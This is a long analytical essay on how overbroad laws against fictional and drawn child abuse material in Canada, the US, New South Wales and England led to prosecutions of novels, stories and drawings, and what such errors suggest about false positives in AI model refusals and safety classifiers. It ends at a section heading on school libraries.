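# What overbroad content laws predict about errors in AI content policy

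## Laws against fictional and drawn material, and what makes a rule overbroad

British law makes it a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, including computer-generated ones. The wording of the ban also unintentionally stopped AI developers from testing whether their models would produce such images, because a tester whose model produced one would have been holding illegal material. The UK government described the problem in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, and Parliament created a defence for testing in 2026.

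Laws against child sexual abuse material mainly cover photographs and films of real children, and the most obvious reason for them is the harm to those children. Several countries also punish fictional material, meaning writing, drawings or other works that depict no real child. Police, prosecutors and customs officers have used these wider laws against horror novels, survivors' writing and gay and lesbian books, as well as the material legislators had in mind. AI companies now write rules on the same subject for their chatbots and image generators. If the legal errors came from the wording of the rules and how officials applied them, software that applies similar wording may make similar errors. Checking this requires knowing what the laws cover, why legislators wanted them, and what it means to call a decision an error.

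### The wording of four laws

Section 163.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) covers pictures of anyone who "is or is depicted as being" under eighteen and engaged in explicit sexual activity. It also covers text that "advocates or counsels" a sexual offence against a minor, and text whose "dominant characteristic" is the description of such an offence "for a sexual purpose". The description category poses the greatest risk to novelists, since a story can fall under it without recommending anything. Parliament added that category in 2005, four years after the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of a narrower version of the section in *R. v. Sharpe*.

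The section also has a merit defence, which protects an accused person whose act has a "legitimate purpose" related to justice, science, medicine, education or art and poses no "undue risk of harm" to minors. A work of undoubted literary merit can still lose the defence if it fails the harm condition. The Quebec court that acquitted the horror novelist Yvan Godbout in 2020 declared the description route and the harm condition invalid, according to the case summary in *Attorney General of Quebec v. Yvan Godbout* (2021). The printed Code still contains both.

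Recent amendments have changed the law's terminology, offences and penalties, but not what the definition covers. *An Act to amend the Criminal Code* (2024) replaced the term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse and exploitation material". Bill C-16 became law in June 2026, as the government announced in *Canada restores mandatory minimums to keep kids safe from predators* (2026). It created an offence of threatening to distribute the material and revived mandatory minimum sentences that courts had found unconstitutional. These include a one-year minimum for possession, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Protecting Victims Act*, so a reader who is wrongly convicted can now face a harsher sentence than a year ago.

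New South Wales law also applies to text. The state's *Crimes Act 1900* defines child abuse material as material that "depicts or describes" someone who "is, appears to be or is implied to be, a child" in a sexual context, or as a victim of cruelty or physical abuse. That part of the definition alone would cover many novels about child abuse, but reasonable persons must also regard the treatment as offensive "in all the circumstances". Merit is only one of several factors in that judgment, along with general standards of decency, whereas a Canadian novelist who satisfies the defence is acquitted.

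Mondaq's *Child pornography and child abuse material offences across Australia* describes *R v Jarrold*, a case about chat-room messages in which the appeal court called it "irrelevant" whether the messages told of fantasies or real acts. The NSW Government has also announced an amendment that would raise the age in child abuse material offences from 16 to 18, so characters aged 16 and 17, the usual age in coming-of-age novels, would count as children.

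The US Constitution does not protect obscenity. Under the test in the US Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide to U.S. Federal Law on Obscenity*, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex and has no serious value as literature, art, politics or science, and if its treatment of sexual conduct is patently offensive. Sexual images of real children are a separate category, which legislators may ban whether or not the images are obscene, because making them harms a child. According to the Federalist Society's page on *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, Congress extended that category in 1996 to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" in sexually explicit conduct. It also added images whose advertising "conveys the impression" that they show a minor in such conduct.

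The Supreme Court struck down both extensions in that case in 2002. As the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals recounted in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Court reasoned that an image involving no actual child is not a record of abuse, and that the 1996 Act had ignored the obscenity test. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that the Act banned "the visual depiction of an idea" (quoted in Education Week, 2002). That idea, teenage sexuality, is an old theme in art and literature. In *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech*, the American Civil Liberties Union, which had filed a brief against the Act, listed works at risk, including the films *Traffic* and *American Beauty* and a picture in a psychology manual.

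Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. Its section on *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* covers "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", and the minor need not exist. Prosecutors can show either that a picture depicts a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene, or that it "is, or appears to be" of a minor in certain graphic acts and lacks serious value. The second option brings back the phrase that the Court had rejected a year earlier, adding a value test but not the other two parts of the obscenity test. The section does not cover text, though general obscenity law still does.

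Prosecutors use the section against drawings. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit heard an appeal from a man whom a jury had convicted over anime images, in a case that also involved images of real children. The Seventh Circuit has since narrowed the section's reach. It held in *Anderegg*, on 25 August 2026, that the government could not punish a man for keeping at home obscene images that he had allegedly generated with the image model Stable Diffusion. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor stand.

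England's offence has the most conditions of the four. Under section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, an image must be pornographic, must contain one of several listed kinds of sexual content, and must be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". It is pornographic only if one must reasonably assume it was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. A panel that would be pornographic on its own may be lawful in the context of a graphic novel's story.

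The official notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* explain that the law covers imaginary children and that a figure's age depends on the "predominant impression" the image gives. The Act exempts films certified by the British Board of Film Classification, unless someone extracts images from them for arousal. No defence mentions art, and the closest one is having a "legitimate reason" for possession. *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013), a law-journal article, called the scope of the offence already broad and argued for limiting it.

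| Law | Text | Drawings | Adults who appear to be minors | Merit defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, s. 163.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if "depicted as" under 18 | Legitimate purpose in justice, science, medicine, education or art, with no undue risk of harm to minors |
| United States, 2003 offence | No | Yes | Yes, for certain graphic acts | Serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value takes a work outside the offence |
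| New South Wales, s. 91FB | Yes | Yes | Yes, also if "implied to be" a child | None in the definition; merit is one factor in judging offensiveness |
| England, s. 62 | No | Yes | Yes, if the predominant impression is of a child | None for art; story context, certified films and "legitimate reason" give some cover |

English law deals with photographs, and with generated pictures that look like photographs, under an older Act of 1978. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed, and notes that some AI-generated images would. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating abuse images, and in England and Wales those images include the prohibited drawings of section 62. A definition that Parliament wrote for cartoons will therefore help decide which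 image models are illegal. The Scottish version of the offence covers only photographs and images that look like them. Neither version was in force in August 2026. Peers had also debated an offence aimed at pornography in which adults role-play children, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

### The legislators' reasons

The arguments for these laws have changed little since 1996, even as the technology has changed. The UK government restated them in May 2026 in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, arguing that offenders use generated images to groom and blackmail children, that the images normalise abuse, and that their volume can make it harder to identify real victims.

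Offenders do use images of real children for grooming. The US Supreme Court accepted evidence of this in 1990, when it allowed states to ban private possession of such images. In *Anderegg*, the government alleges that the defendant sent generated images to a minor's Instagram account. The factsheet doesn't include a figure for how common this is, or any information on whether offenders use prose or cartoons in the same way. In 2002 the Court did not dispute the danger but rejected a ban as the remedy, because a government cannot ban what adults read on the grounds that some of it may reach children. A law against sending the material to a child addresses the danger directly, and Anderegg still faces a charge of that kind.

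It is harder to assess whether viewing fictional material makes someone more likely to abuse a child or to think abuse is normal. People who seek out the material often already have a sexual interest in children, so finding it on an offender's computer doesn't show which came first. The factsheet's statistics count images, so they are evidence of supply but not much evidence of effects on viewers. In 2002 the Supreme Court rejected encouragement of offending as a reason for a ban because the link between the images and later crimes was too indirect. The ruling was about how much proof a ban on speech needs, and it left open whether fictional material is harmful.

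The argument that generated images are hard to tell from photographs has gained the most force since 2002, when it was largely a forecast. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet reports a rise of 26,385% in a year, which implies about 13 videos in 2024. If investigators cannot tell which pictures show a real child, they may spend time looking for children who do not exist, and defendants can claim that every picture is synthetic. The Seventh Circuit expressed "some concerns" about where the precedents draw the line, but held that only the Supreme Court could change it. One judge wrote in a concurrence that further guidance would help (Mealey's, *7th Circuit*, 2026).

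Many generated images also use the face of a real child. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Such images are not fictional, and the 2002 ruling did not affect the American ban on doctored pictures of real children.

These reasons do not apply equally to every medium. Nobody mistakes a paragraph or a cartoon for a photograph, so the identification argument, the best supported of them, does not justify banning either. The grooming and encouragement arguments still apply to prose, but the evidence for them is thin. Text that gives practical instruction is different, and British law has a separate offence for manuals with "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". Canada's description route and the New South Wales definition are much wider and cover novels, even though the strongest justification for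 such rules concerns pictures.

### Overbreadth and vagueness

In American law, a court can strike down a whole statute as overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the speech it may lawfully forbid. This holds even if the government could properly have punished the person who brought the challenge. Courts allow such challenges because an overbroad law also deters people who never come to court. A publisher who fears prosecution drops a lawful book, so no judge gets the chance to rule on it.

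An ordinary challenge is narrower. In *Anderegg*, the court considered only the facts before it and left the 2003 offence in force for everyone else. Hall and Carpenter (2026) made a similarly narrow challenge over hand-drawn cartoons in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asking the Supreme Court whether the offence is constitutional as applied to a drawing that involves no real or real-looking person.

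Vagueness is a different defect from overbreadth. A law is vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to decide as they please. A school rule against "any book in which a person under eighteen kisses someone" is clear but far too broad. A rule against "unwholesome books" might catch very little, but librarians could not know in advance which books it covered. The challengers in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* alleged both defects, and the Court decided the case on overbreadth, as the free-speech group FIRE notes on its page about the case. A phrase such as "appears to be a minor" can be both overbroad and vague, because it covers adults who look young and people disagree about who looks seventeen.

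Vague and overbroad rules also need different remedies. Better training or clearer examples can help officials apply a vague rule consistently. Applying an overbroad rule more accurately makes things worse, because a screener who follows the words exactly will stop everything they wrongly cover.

Canadian courts test for overbreadth by asking whether a law catches conduct that has no connection with its purpose. Carolino (2020), in *Quebec court acquits fiction author of child pornography charges*, reported that the judge in Godbout's case found that the provisions caught literature that neither endorses nor promotes paedophilia. Outside constitutional law, this test is also more useful than one based on free speech, since companies don't owe anyone a right to free speech in their content policies. In this sense, a rule is overbroad when its wording covers much material that its purpose gives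 no reason to forbid.

### What counts as a wrong decision

A false positive is material that someone blocks or punishes although the rule's purpose does not call for it. A false negative is material that someone lets through although the purpose calls for stopping it. Both definitions depend on the rule's purpose, and people disagree about purposes, so it helps to have more than one standard for identifying errors.

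A later court's reversal is the easiest sign of error to observe, because it has a date, written reasons and legal authority. But courts reverse for many reasons. The possession charge against Anderegg failed because he allegedly kept the images at home. No judge suggested that photo-realistic images of child abuse lay outside the law's purpose, so it would be a mistake to count that ruling as a false positive. Most errors also never lead to a reversal. When an author pleads guilty or a bookshop gives up a parcel, no court rules on the material, and material that an official wrongly allowed seldom reaches a court.

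Any decision, litigated or not, can be checked against the rule's stated purpose by asking what harm the legislators or the company named and whether the work could plausibly contribute to it. The answer depends largely on how precisely they named the harm. Sexual exploitation of children is specific enough to leave a survivor's memoir outside the rule, but "normalisation" is so vague that a determined censor could argue the rule covers the memoir.

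Independent readers can check both. Several people read the work without knowing what happened to it, judge it against the written standard, and record their answers separately, which shows how often they agree. This method can detect false negatives as well as false positives, while counting reversals cannot detect both. Its weakness is that readers may agree because they share a prejudice, such as seeing gay characters as more sexual than straight ones. A decision that fails all three tests is about as clear an example of error as this subject offers. When the tests give different results, the reason for the difference usually matters more than which result is more common.

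### Four layers of control in an AI system

A statute's wording is easy to tell apart from its application, but an AI company controls content through several mechanisms, only some of which have wording that an outsider can read. A model spec is the company's published description of how its model should behave, for instance whether it should help with a dark novel. A usage policy limits what customers may do with the product, and a user who breaches it can lose their account even if the model complied. The model's trained refusals are habits learned from examples and from ratings of its answers, and they may be stricter or looser than the spec its trainers had in mind. A refusal of a request that the company's rules allow is an over-refusal. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels text or images as allowed or forbidden, typically by giving each a score and blocking whatever passes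 a threshold. It may check the user's request, the model's answer or both. A scene that the spec allows can therefore still fail to reach a novelist, because the model declines to write it or the classifier blocks it. The two failures can look the same to the novelist, but the first calls for different training and the second perhaps only for a different threshold.

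## Prosecutions of novels, stories and drawings

In seven cases from Canada, Australia, Sweden and the United States, officials applied these laws to novels, stories and drawings. The most detailed ruling came from a Quebec prosecution over a horror novel. The judge also considered which other books the law's wording would cover.

### A horror novel in Quebec

Éditions AdA published Yvan Godbout's *Hansel et Gretel* in October 2017. The novel, about 250 pages long, retells the fairy tale as horror and science fiction. A brother and sister suffer physical, psychological and sexual abuse, some of it from their father. Costco sold the book, which carried a warning about explicit passages. Carter (2019) noted in *Quebec Police Confiscate Horror Novel; Author and Publisher Face Porn Charges* that it was also a finalist for the 2018 Prix Aurora-Boréal, a literary award.

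In January 2018, a professor complained to the police about a page describing a sexual assault on a child, according to *Canada* (2020), a statement by the writers' organisation PEN International calling for the charges to be dropped. An officer of the Sûreté du Québec, the provincial police, interviewed Godbout that month. The publisher withdrew the e-book, heard nothing more, and put it back on sale in April.

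Sources give different dates for his arrest. The registry of the Supreme Court of Canada puts it in 2018. Godbout's testimony also puts it in 2018, as summarised in the Quebec Superior Court's *Godbout c. Procureure générale du Québec* (2020), where he recalled officers arriving two months after the first interview. But according to the agreed facts listed in the same judgment, the publisher withdrew the e-book again on 14 March 2019, after a second police visit. The charge also covers acts up to February 2019. The police therefore almost certainly arrested him on 14 March 2019, the date PEN International gives.

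Officers came at six in the morning with warrants and took Godbout's phones, computers and copies of the novel. They questioned him for about five hours, partly about his sex life with his male partner. Justice Marc-André Blanchard, who heard the case, called these methods surprising, even exorbitant, against an author who had sold his book openly. He said this view played no part in his ruling.

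Prosecutors charged Godbout with producing child pornography, the Criminal Code's term at the time, and also charged the publisher. They used a direct indictment, which sends a case to trial without a preliminary hearing on whether there is enough evidence. Godbout faced one to fourteen years in prison. His lawyer told PEN International that the Crown was "trying something that has never been tried in the past in Canada". Godbout testified that he had stopped writing, had put half the value of his home into his defence, and had attempted suicide in December 2019.

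The prosecution accepted that the novel had a legitimate artistic purpose but still disputed the harm condition of the merit defence. Both sides had commissioned expert reports. One expert was to assess whether fiction of this kind harms minors, and another whether the novel's narrative techniques aimed to arouse the reader. Neither side called its experts, so no court decided whether *Hansel et Gretel* endangered anyone. Blanchard acquitted Godbout and the publisher on 24 September 2020 because he had found the provisions behind the charges unconstitutional.

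### Depicting abuse and endorsing it

Blanchard's reasoning starts from the law before 2005, when a text was illegal only if it advocated or counselled a sexual offence against a minor. In *Sharpe*, the Supreme Court of Canada had explained that this requirement excluded works such as Nabokov's *Lolita*, Boccaccio's *Decameron* and Plato's *Symposium*, which portray or discuss sexual activity with children but, viewed objectively, do not actively encourage it. After Parliament added the description category in 2005, an author could break the law without endorsing anything.

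Blanchard noticed that Irwin Cotler, the justice minister who introduced the change, had still spoken to a parliamentary committee about texts that advocate the abuse of children. The new category does not require a text to advocate abuse.

To show how much the category covered, the defence submitted narrative specialist Michel Veilleux's survey of French-language editions. It included extracts from Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye*, Stephen King's *It*, the diaries of André Gide and several memoirs by survivors of abuse. Blanchard had no doubt that the extracts were child pornography, and concluded that libraries and bookshops holding such works could be charged with possession or distribution. The merit defence did not reassure him, because almost any text on the subject might feed the fantasies of someone already inclined to abuse children, and so fail the harm condition.

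The attorney general of Quebec argued that a text can do harm without recommending anything. Degrading portrayals may change how people regard a group and make some people more willing to mistreat its members. This is a serious objection to drawing the line at endorsement, since a story written to arouse can present abuse as pleasant without urging anyone to commit it.

Blanchard replied that the evidence of harm accepted in *Sharpe* concerned photographs, videos and texts that encourage offences. An Ontario appeal court had since called any text within the definition "inherently harmful", but that court relied on a case about images. Quebec had not shown that banning texts which neither advocate nor counsel abuse gave children any extra protection. He was also unwilling to trust prosecutors to leave respectable books alone. He held that a ban on written material needs an element of advocating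 or counselling, or something equivalent.

A tension in the ruling affects how far the wording was to blame. In a case about text messages, the Ontario court had judged the offending messages by themselves, although they filled only 36 of more than 4,000 pages. Blanchard saw that judging a novel this way would condemn it. He had counted fourteen passages in *Hansel et Gretel* that might meet the definition, and the dominant characteristic of a passage about abuse is bound to be abuse. He therefore followed a 1962 Supreme Court decision on *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which requires judges to read the whole book.

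But *Lolita*, *The Bluest Eye* and Godbout's novel might all fall outside the definition if each is read as a whole. *Sharpe* had also interpreted "sexual purpose" narrowly, as an apparent intention to arouse. A court could perhaps have kept the provision and told prosecutors to apply it to fewer books. In applying to the Supreme Court of Canada, the attorney general raised a similar question, whether the provision was justified "when properly interpreted". On that view, much of the error lay in how police and prosecutors read the law. Blanchard answered that the text gave authors too little protection against such readings.

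In its *Judgment* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the application on 22 April "for want of jurisdiction", meaning that it had no power to hear that appeal. It therefore neither approved nor rejected Blanchard's reasoning. The acquittal stands, but his ruling does not bind courts in other provinces. Godbout said after the acquittal that fiction writers across the country could "breathe again", as reported in paNOW's *Author says acquittal on child pornography charges allows him to 'breathe again'* (2020), but this was too optimistic for writers outside Quebec.

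### Sharpe's stories and Langer's paintings

Parliament created the category used against Godbout in response to the acquittal of another author, Robin Sharpe of Vancouver. Canadian customs officers seized computer discs from Sharpe in 1995, and police later searched his home. They found sexual stories he had written about minors, as well as photographs of real boys. Sharpe challenged the possession offence, and in 2001 the Supreme Court upheld it with two exceptions. One protects writing or pictures that a person creates alone and keeps for private use. The other protects private recordings that a person makes or appears in, as long as they show no unlawful sexual activity.

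In 2002, the Supreme Court of British Columbia convicted Sharpe at trial over the photographs and acquitted him over the stories. Cotler later summarised the court's reasons for Parliament, in remarks that the Quebec Superior Court quoted. By his account, the court found that the stories did not advocate or counsel offences, and that even if they had, Sharpe could have relied on the artistic merit defence that then existed. Cotler thought this showed that the law was failing to protect children and presented the 2005 amendments as the remedy.

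The acquittal is the hardest case for the distinction between depicting and endorsing. Someone who believes that arousing stories about children encourage abuse will consider it a false negative, caused by the same requirement that Blanchard later demanded. Parliament rewrote the law to cover work like Sharpe's, and fourteen years later prosecutors used the new wording against a horror novel that presents abuse as horrifying. Writers' groups had foreseen this, and the Quebec writers' union objected to the bill before a Senate committee in June 2005, with support from booksellers, librarians and artists.

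The harm condition has a similar history. In December 1993, a few months after Canada's first child pornography law took effect, Toronto police seized paintings and drawings by Eli Langer from the Mercer Union gallery. The show included imagined sexual scenes with children, and a newspaper review had drawn attention to it. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Langer and the gallery's director, but asked a court to order the works forfeited. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Langer* (1995), Justice David McCombs returned them to Langer. He found that they had artistic merit and that their purpose was to lament the abuse of children. His reasoning is close to the distinction Blanchard drew twenty-five years later.

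McCombs also held that a work could count as having artistic merit only if it met community standards, meaning that it did not expose children to harm. The Supreme Court rejected this limit in *Sharpe* because Parliament had not written it into the law and the defence was meant to let merit outweigh possible harm. In 2005 Parliament added its own harm condition, which Blanchard struck down in 2020. Over those years Canadian judges and legislators repeatedly changed their minds about whether a work with real merit can still be criminal, though the kinds of books and pictures at issue changed little.

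### Cartoons in three countries

A court judging a drawing may first have to decide whether the figure in it counts as a person, as the Supreme Court of New South Wales did in *McEwen v. Simmons* in December 2008. A magistrate had convicted Alan McEwen of possessing child pornography after police found sexual cartoons on his computer that parodied *The Simpsons* and featured the show's children. The magistrate fined him 3,000 Australian dollars and put him on a good-behaviour bond.

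On appeal, McEwen argued that a cartoon character is not a "person". Justice Michael Adams acknowledged that the figures had four-fingered hands and faces unlike any human's, but held that the word could include an imaginary person drawn unrealistically. He reasoned that the law aimed partly to deter material, including cartoons, that could increase demand for material produced through abuse. He did not require evidence that parodies of *The Simpsons* have this effect.

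Sweden's Supreme Court came to nearly the opposite conclusion in June 2012. Prosecutors had charged Simon Lundström, a professional translator of manga (Japanese comics), over drawings on his computer. A district court convicted him in 2010, and an appeal court upheld the conviction over 39 of the drawings. The Supreme Court agreed that all 39 were pornographic pictures of children within the statute. But it found that nobody could mistake the figures in 38 of them for real children, and that punishing him for possessing those would restrict freedom of expression more than the law's purpose required. It considered the remaining drawing realistic but held that his work justified possessing it. The court left the broad definition in place and used the law's purpose to limit punishment, whereas Adams had relied on purpose to support a wide definition.

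The American case went against the collector even though he won part of the legal argument. In 2006 inspectors intercepted a parcel of manga from Japan addressed to Christopher Handley in Iowa. Agents then searched his home and took more than a thousand comics and other publications. The charges, under the 2003 offence that covers drawings, were based on only a handful of them. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), federal district judge James Gritzner ruled that the parts of the offence that do not require a picture to be obscene were unconstitutional. The charges under the parts that require obscenity remained.

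A jury would have had to decide whether the comics were obscene, including whether they had serious artistic value. It might have found them obscene under American law, or it might have acquitted Handley, but he pleaded guilty in 2009, so no jury decided. A judge sentenced him to six months in prison in 2010. The American story writer Karen Fletcher had also pleaded guilty, in 2008, in an obscenity case over text.

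### An adult character in a Sydney novel

Lauren Mastrosa, then a marketing executive at a Christian charity, wrote *Daddy's Little Toy* under a pen name. In the novel, an 18-year-old woman role-plays as a toddler with an older man. Mastrosa's lawyers argued in her defence that the main character was 18. State law treated people under 16 as children, according to Mondaq's *What is the meaning of child abuse material*.

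Mastrosa released the book to 21 advance readers in March 2025. Someone complained through Crime Stoppers, a service that passes tips to the police, and officers searched her home and found 16 printed copies. They charged her with producing, possessing and disseminating child abuse material. Her barrister, Margaret Cunneen, told the court that Mastrosa was horrified by how people had understood the book and that she had stopped its publication.

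The police assigned one officer to read the entire novel. Bolza's *Author horrified toddler taboo book seen as pedophilic* reported his testimony that officers received no formal training in classifying such material. When Cunneen asked what he knew about the type of role-play in the book, the officer said he had done "some light reading". He disputed that the character was always 18, citing an early section in which the man thinks about what she was like at three. But he conceded that all references to intercourse or sexual touching came in sections where she was 18.

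Cunneen argued that the law does not prohibit writing about adults who play these roles, and compared the character to a man wearing a nappy on a Mardi Gras float. The prosecutor replied that a few statements of the character's age could not change what individual chapters showed. He said that anyone who tore those chapters out and read them alone would be reading child abuse material. Blanchard had refused to judge a novel this way, although the Ontario court had judged text messages similarly.

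The magistrate, Bree Chisholm, did read the whole book. On 10 February 2026 she found Mastrosa guilty on all three charges. 1News reported her reasoning in *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds*. She accepted that the text repeatedly gave the character's age as 18, but held that it also implied she was a child. The character talks, plays and throws tantrums like a toddler, and needs the same care as one. Chisholm thought it important that this language recurs in the sexual scenes. In her view, it left the reader with a mental image of a man and a young child. She concluded that a reasonable reader would find the novel offensive, which the New South Wales definition also requires.

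On 28 April Chisholm sentenced Mastrosa to an 18-month community corrections order, which is served outside prison, and placed her on the Child Protection Register for eight years. The prosecutor had argued that the book normalised abuse and fuelled the market for exploitation. Cunneen said her client had set out to write an erotic book and had made a mistake, according to Bolza's *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*.

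Mastrosa immediately appealed against both conviction and sentence. Parramatta District Court was due to hear the appeal in June 2026, according to Bolza's *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*, but the press does not appear to have reported the outcome. Such appeals can succeed solely because the material does not meet the offensiveness requirement. LEAP Legal Software's *2019 NSWDC 255*, a machine-written case summary, describes a District Court judge quashing a magistrate's conviction over 21 drawings on that ground.

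People who see the conviction as an error usually point first to the book's plot. *The Global Crackdown on Creativity* (Romano, 2026) calls the book an erotic romance about a role-play kink and places the case in a worldwide trend of governments criminalising creative expression and sexuality. The characters are adults pretending to be children, so the novel involves no child, real or imaginary. The prosecutor's claim about the market is also hard to reconcile with 21 readers and a cancelled release.

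The argument that the law worked as intended rests on the words "implied to be". If the stated age were decisive, anyone could make a story about a small child legal by adding a sentence saying that she is 18. Legislators who want to cover such stories need a phrase that applies regardless of the stated age, and Chisholm used it for that purpose after reading the entire book. The legislature chose the phrase, so a critic who thinks the result is wrong may have more reason to blame the definition than the magistrate.

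The two sides disagree about what "implied" refers to. It could refer to what is true within the story, where the woman is an adult playing a part, or to the picture the words put in a reader's mind, which is how Chisholm took it. The distinction between depicting and endorsing doesn't help, because the dispute is about what the novel depicts. The early section about the character at age three weakens the defence's reading but doesn't make it absurd.

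Godbout's novel is a much clearer false positive, because the prosecution conceded his artistic purpose and the book presents abuse as terrible. Mastrosa's case is better recorded as disputed, at least until the appeal court's reasons are known. A classifier trained to treat her conviction as an obvious mistake, or to treat every adult role-play story as a crime, would be learning one side of an unresolved argument.

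### The seven cases side by side

| Case | What alerted officials, and who screened first | What triggered action | When merit came up | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer, Canada | Newspaper review; Toronto police | Imagined sexual scenes with children | Court hearing on forfeiture, after the seizure | Artist got the works back after 16 months |
| Sharpe, Canada | Border inspection; customs officers | Sexual stories about minors | Trial, seven years after the first seizure | Acquittal on the stories, conviction over photographs |
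| Handley, United States | Parcel from Japan; mail inspectors | Drawn figures who looked like minors | No jury considered it | Guilty plea; six months in prison, nearly four years after the parcel |
| McEwen, New South Wales | Files on a computer; police | Cartoon children | Not an issue on appeal | Conviction upheld in 2008 |
| Lundström, Sweden | Files on a computer; police | Manga figures who looked like children | Supreme Court weighed free expression and his profession | Acquittal two years after the first conviction |
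| Godbout, Canada | Professor's complaint; provincial police | Passages depicting abuse | Prosecution conceded artistic purpose by mid-2020 | Acquittal 32 months after the first police interview |
| Mastrosa, New South Wales | Crime Stoppers complaint; state police | Adult character who acts like a toddler | At the verdict, if at all, as one factor in offensiveness | Guilty after 11 months; appeal lodged |

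Literary or artistic merit came up late in these cases, if at all. None of these records shows a police or customs officer weighing it before seizing a work, and Godbout still faced trial even after a concession by the prosecution. The officer in Mastrosa's case had read the whole novel but had no training for the judgment he was making, so the problem was not always that the first screener saw only an excerpt.

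Courts can also reach opposite verdicts on similar material. Unrealistic drawings led to a conviction in Sydney and an acquittal in Stockholm, partly because the judges drew different conclusions from the purpose of their laws. This is another reason not to treat a court's verdict as the correct answer.

These seven cases show how a wrong decision can happen and how long it can take to correct, but not how often such errors happen. Godbout's lawyers argued that prosecutors had used the 2005 provisions only sporadically, and Blanchard pointed out that bookshops kept selling comparable books without being charged. Nobody knows how many novels police officers read after a complaint and decided to leave alone. The known cases usually involve a defendant who fought the charge or a story that reporters found interesting.

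## Survivors' writing in criminal and school-library cases

Karen Fletcher, the American writer who pleaded guilty to obscenity charges in 2008, said she had been sexually abused as a child and wrote to cope with it. Few survivors have been prosecuted over their own writing. Far more often, American school libraries have removed books about sexual abuse, including survivors' memoirs, under state laws on sexual content. Removal is much milder than prosecution, since the author faces no charge and the book stays on sale.

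### The Red Rose prosecution

Fletcher lived in Donora, Pennsylvania, and ran a website called Red Rose Stories. Anyone could read excerpts, and 29 subscribers paid ten dollars a month for full stories about the sexual abuse, torture and murder of children. She wrote most of them herself, according to the Department of Justice's *Pennsylvania Woman Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced on Obscenity Charges* (2008). Hettena's *The power of words* (2008) describes an affidavit in which Fletcher called the writing cathartic and said she did not know whether the stories came from her own experiences or she had made them up.

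In September 2006 federal prosecutors charged her with six counts of distributing obscene material online, one for each story. They used general obscenity law, which also covers text. Her lawyers said the federal government had not prosecuted a purely written work since 1973, according to Calvert and Richards's *A War Over Words* (2008). In 1973 the Supreme Court set out the present obscenity test and indicated, in a case about a novel without pictures, that words alone could be obscene. Prosecutors could therefore have brought such cases throughout the intervening years.

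Mary Beth Buchanan, the chief federal prosecutor for western Pennsylvania, said the origin of the stories was "irrelevant" and argued that such material "emboldens individuals who have an interest in sexually exploiting children". Calvert and Richards objected that the Supreme Court had rejected this reasoning in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. But that ruling protected images that were not obscene. Prosecutors do not have to prove that obscene material harms anyone, so Buchanan could have won without arguing that the stories were dangerous.

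Buchanan was probably also right that Fletcher's reasons for writing did not matter to the charge, because the author's motive is not a separate part of the obscenity test. A jury might still have treated Fletcher's history as evidence that the stories had serious value. According to Las Vegas Weekly's *Obscenity vs Free Speech*, Buchanan accepted that people may write what they like at home and said the crime was distributing it.

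At the plea hearing on 7 August 2008, her colleague Stephen Kaufman called the stories "more horrific" than images and videos of child pornography. Fletcher's lawyer, Lawrence Walters, found it very odd to treat written thoughts as worse than the actual abuse of children. Kaufman also said that the subscribers had a violent sexual interest in children. Fletcher had given investigators her customer list, but Pittsburgh City Paper's *The Next Chapter* found no prosecution of anyone identified as a customer. Hilden (2008) suggested in *A Plea Is Entered in an Obscenity Prosecution* that some subscribers may have been survivors themselves. Kaufman could have been right about most of them, but no court heard evidence on who they were.

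### Why Fletcher pleaded guilty, and what her plea left undecided

Walters, a free-speech specialist who worked without pay, had filed an 81-page motion to dismiss and promised to prepare for trial. But Fletcher had depression and agoraphobia, an anxiety disorder that can cause panic attacks away from home. As prison became a more real prospect, she took the plea bargain. Walters said Fletcher could not have faced a trial or sat in a cell during an appeal.

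Judge Joy Flowers Conti sentenced Fletcher to five years' probation, with the first six months in home detention. Fletcher also paid a $1,000 fine and forfeited the computer equipment she had used for the site. Conti said she would have imposed prison if the government had not recommended home confinement. She told Fletcher that a child could have suffered if any reader had acted on a story. Walters considered the sentence a very good result for his client, who already rarely left her house.

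At a trial, the prosecution would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that each story lacked serious value. Jurors would have read the stories, and both sides could have called experts on literature or on how survivors write about trauma. Her guilty plea made this unnecessary, as Christopher Handley's did a year later. When a defendant pleads guilty, the judge checks only that the plea is voluntary and has some factual basis.

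The plea is therefore better evidence of Fletcher's fears than of the value of her stories. A writer with the same illness and a strong defence might well have made the same choice. The Digital Media Law Project, which keeps summaries of such cases, notes that the government had never won a conviction over text alone under the current obscenity test. Her plea produced a conviction without a ruling on whether the test should apply to text.

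Fletcher's case is best recorded as disputed, like Lauren Mastrosa's conviction in Sydney, rather than as a clear false positive. Fletcher sold extreme stories about invented children and did not present them as an account of her own experience. A jury might or might not have found some value in them, and independent readers would probably disagree too. Memoirs and literary novels about abuse are much clearer examples of false positives, and the recorded cases involving them come mostly from school libraries.

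### Memoirs and novels in school libraries

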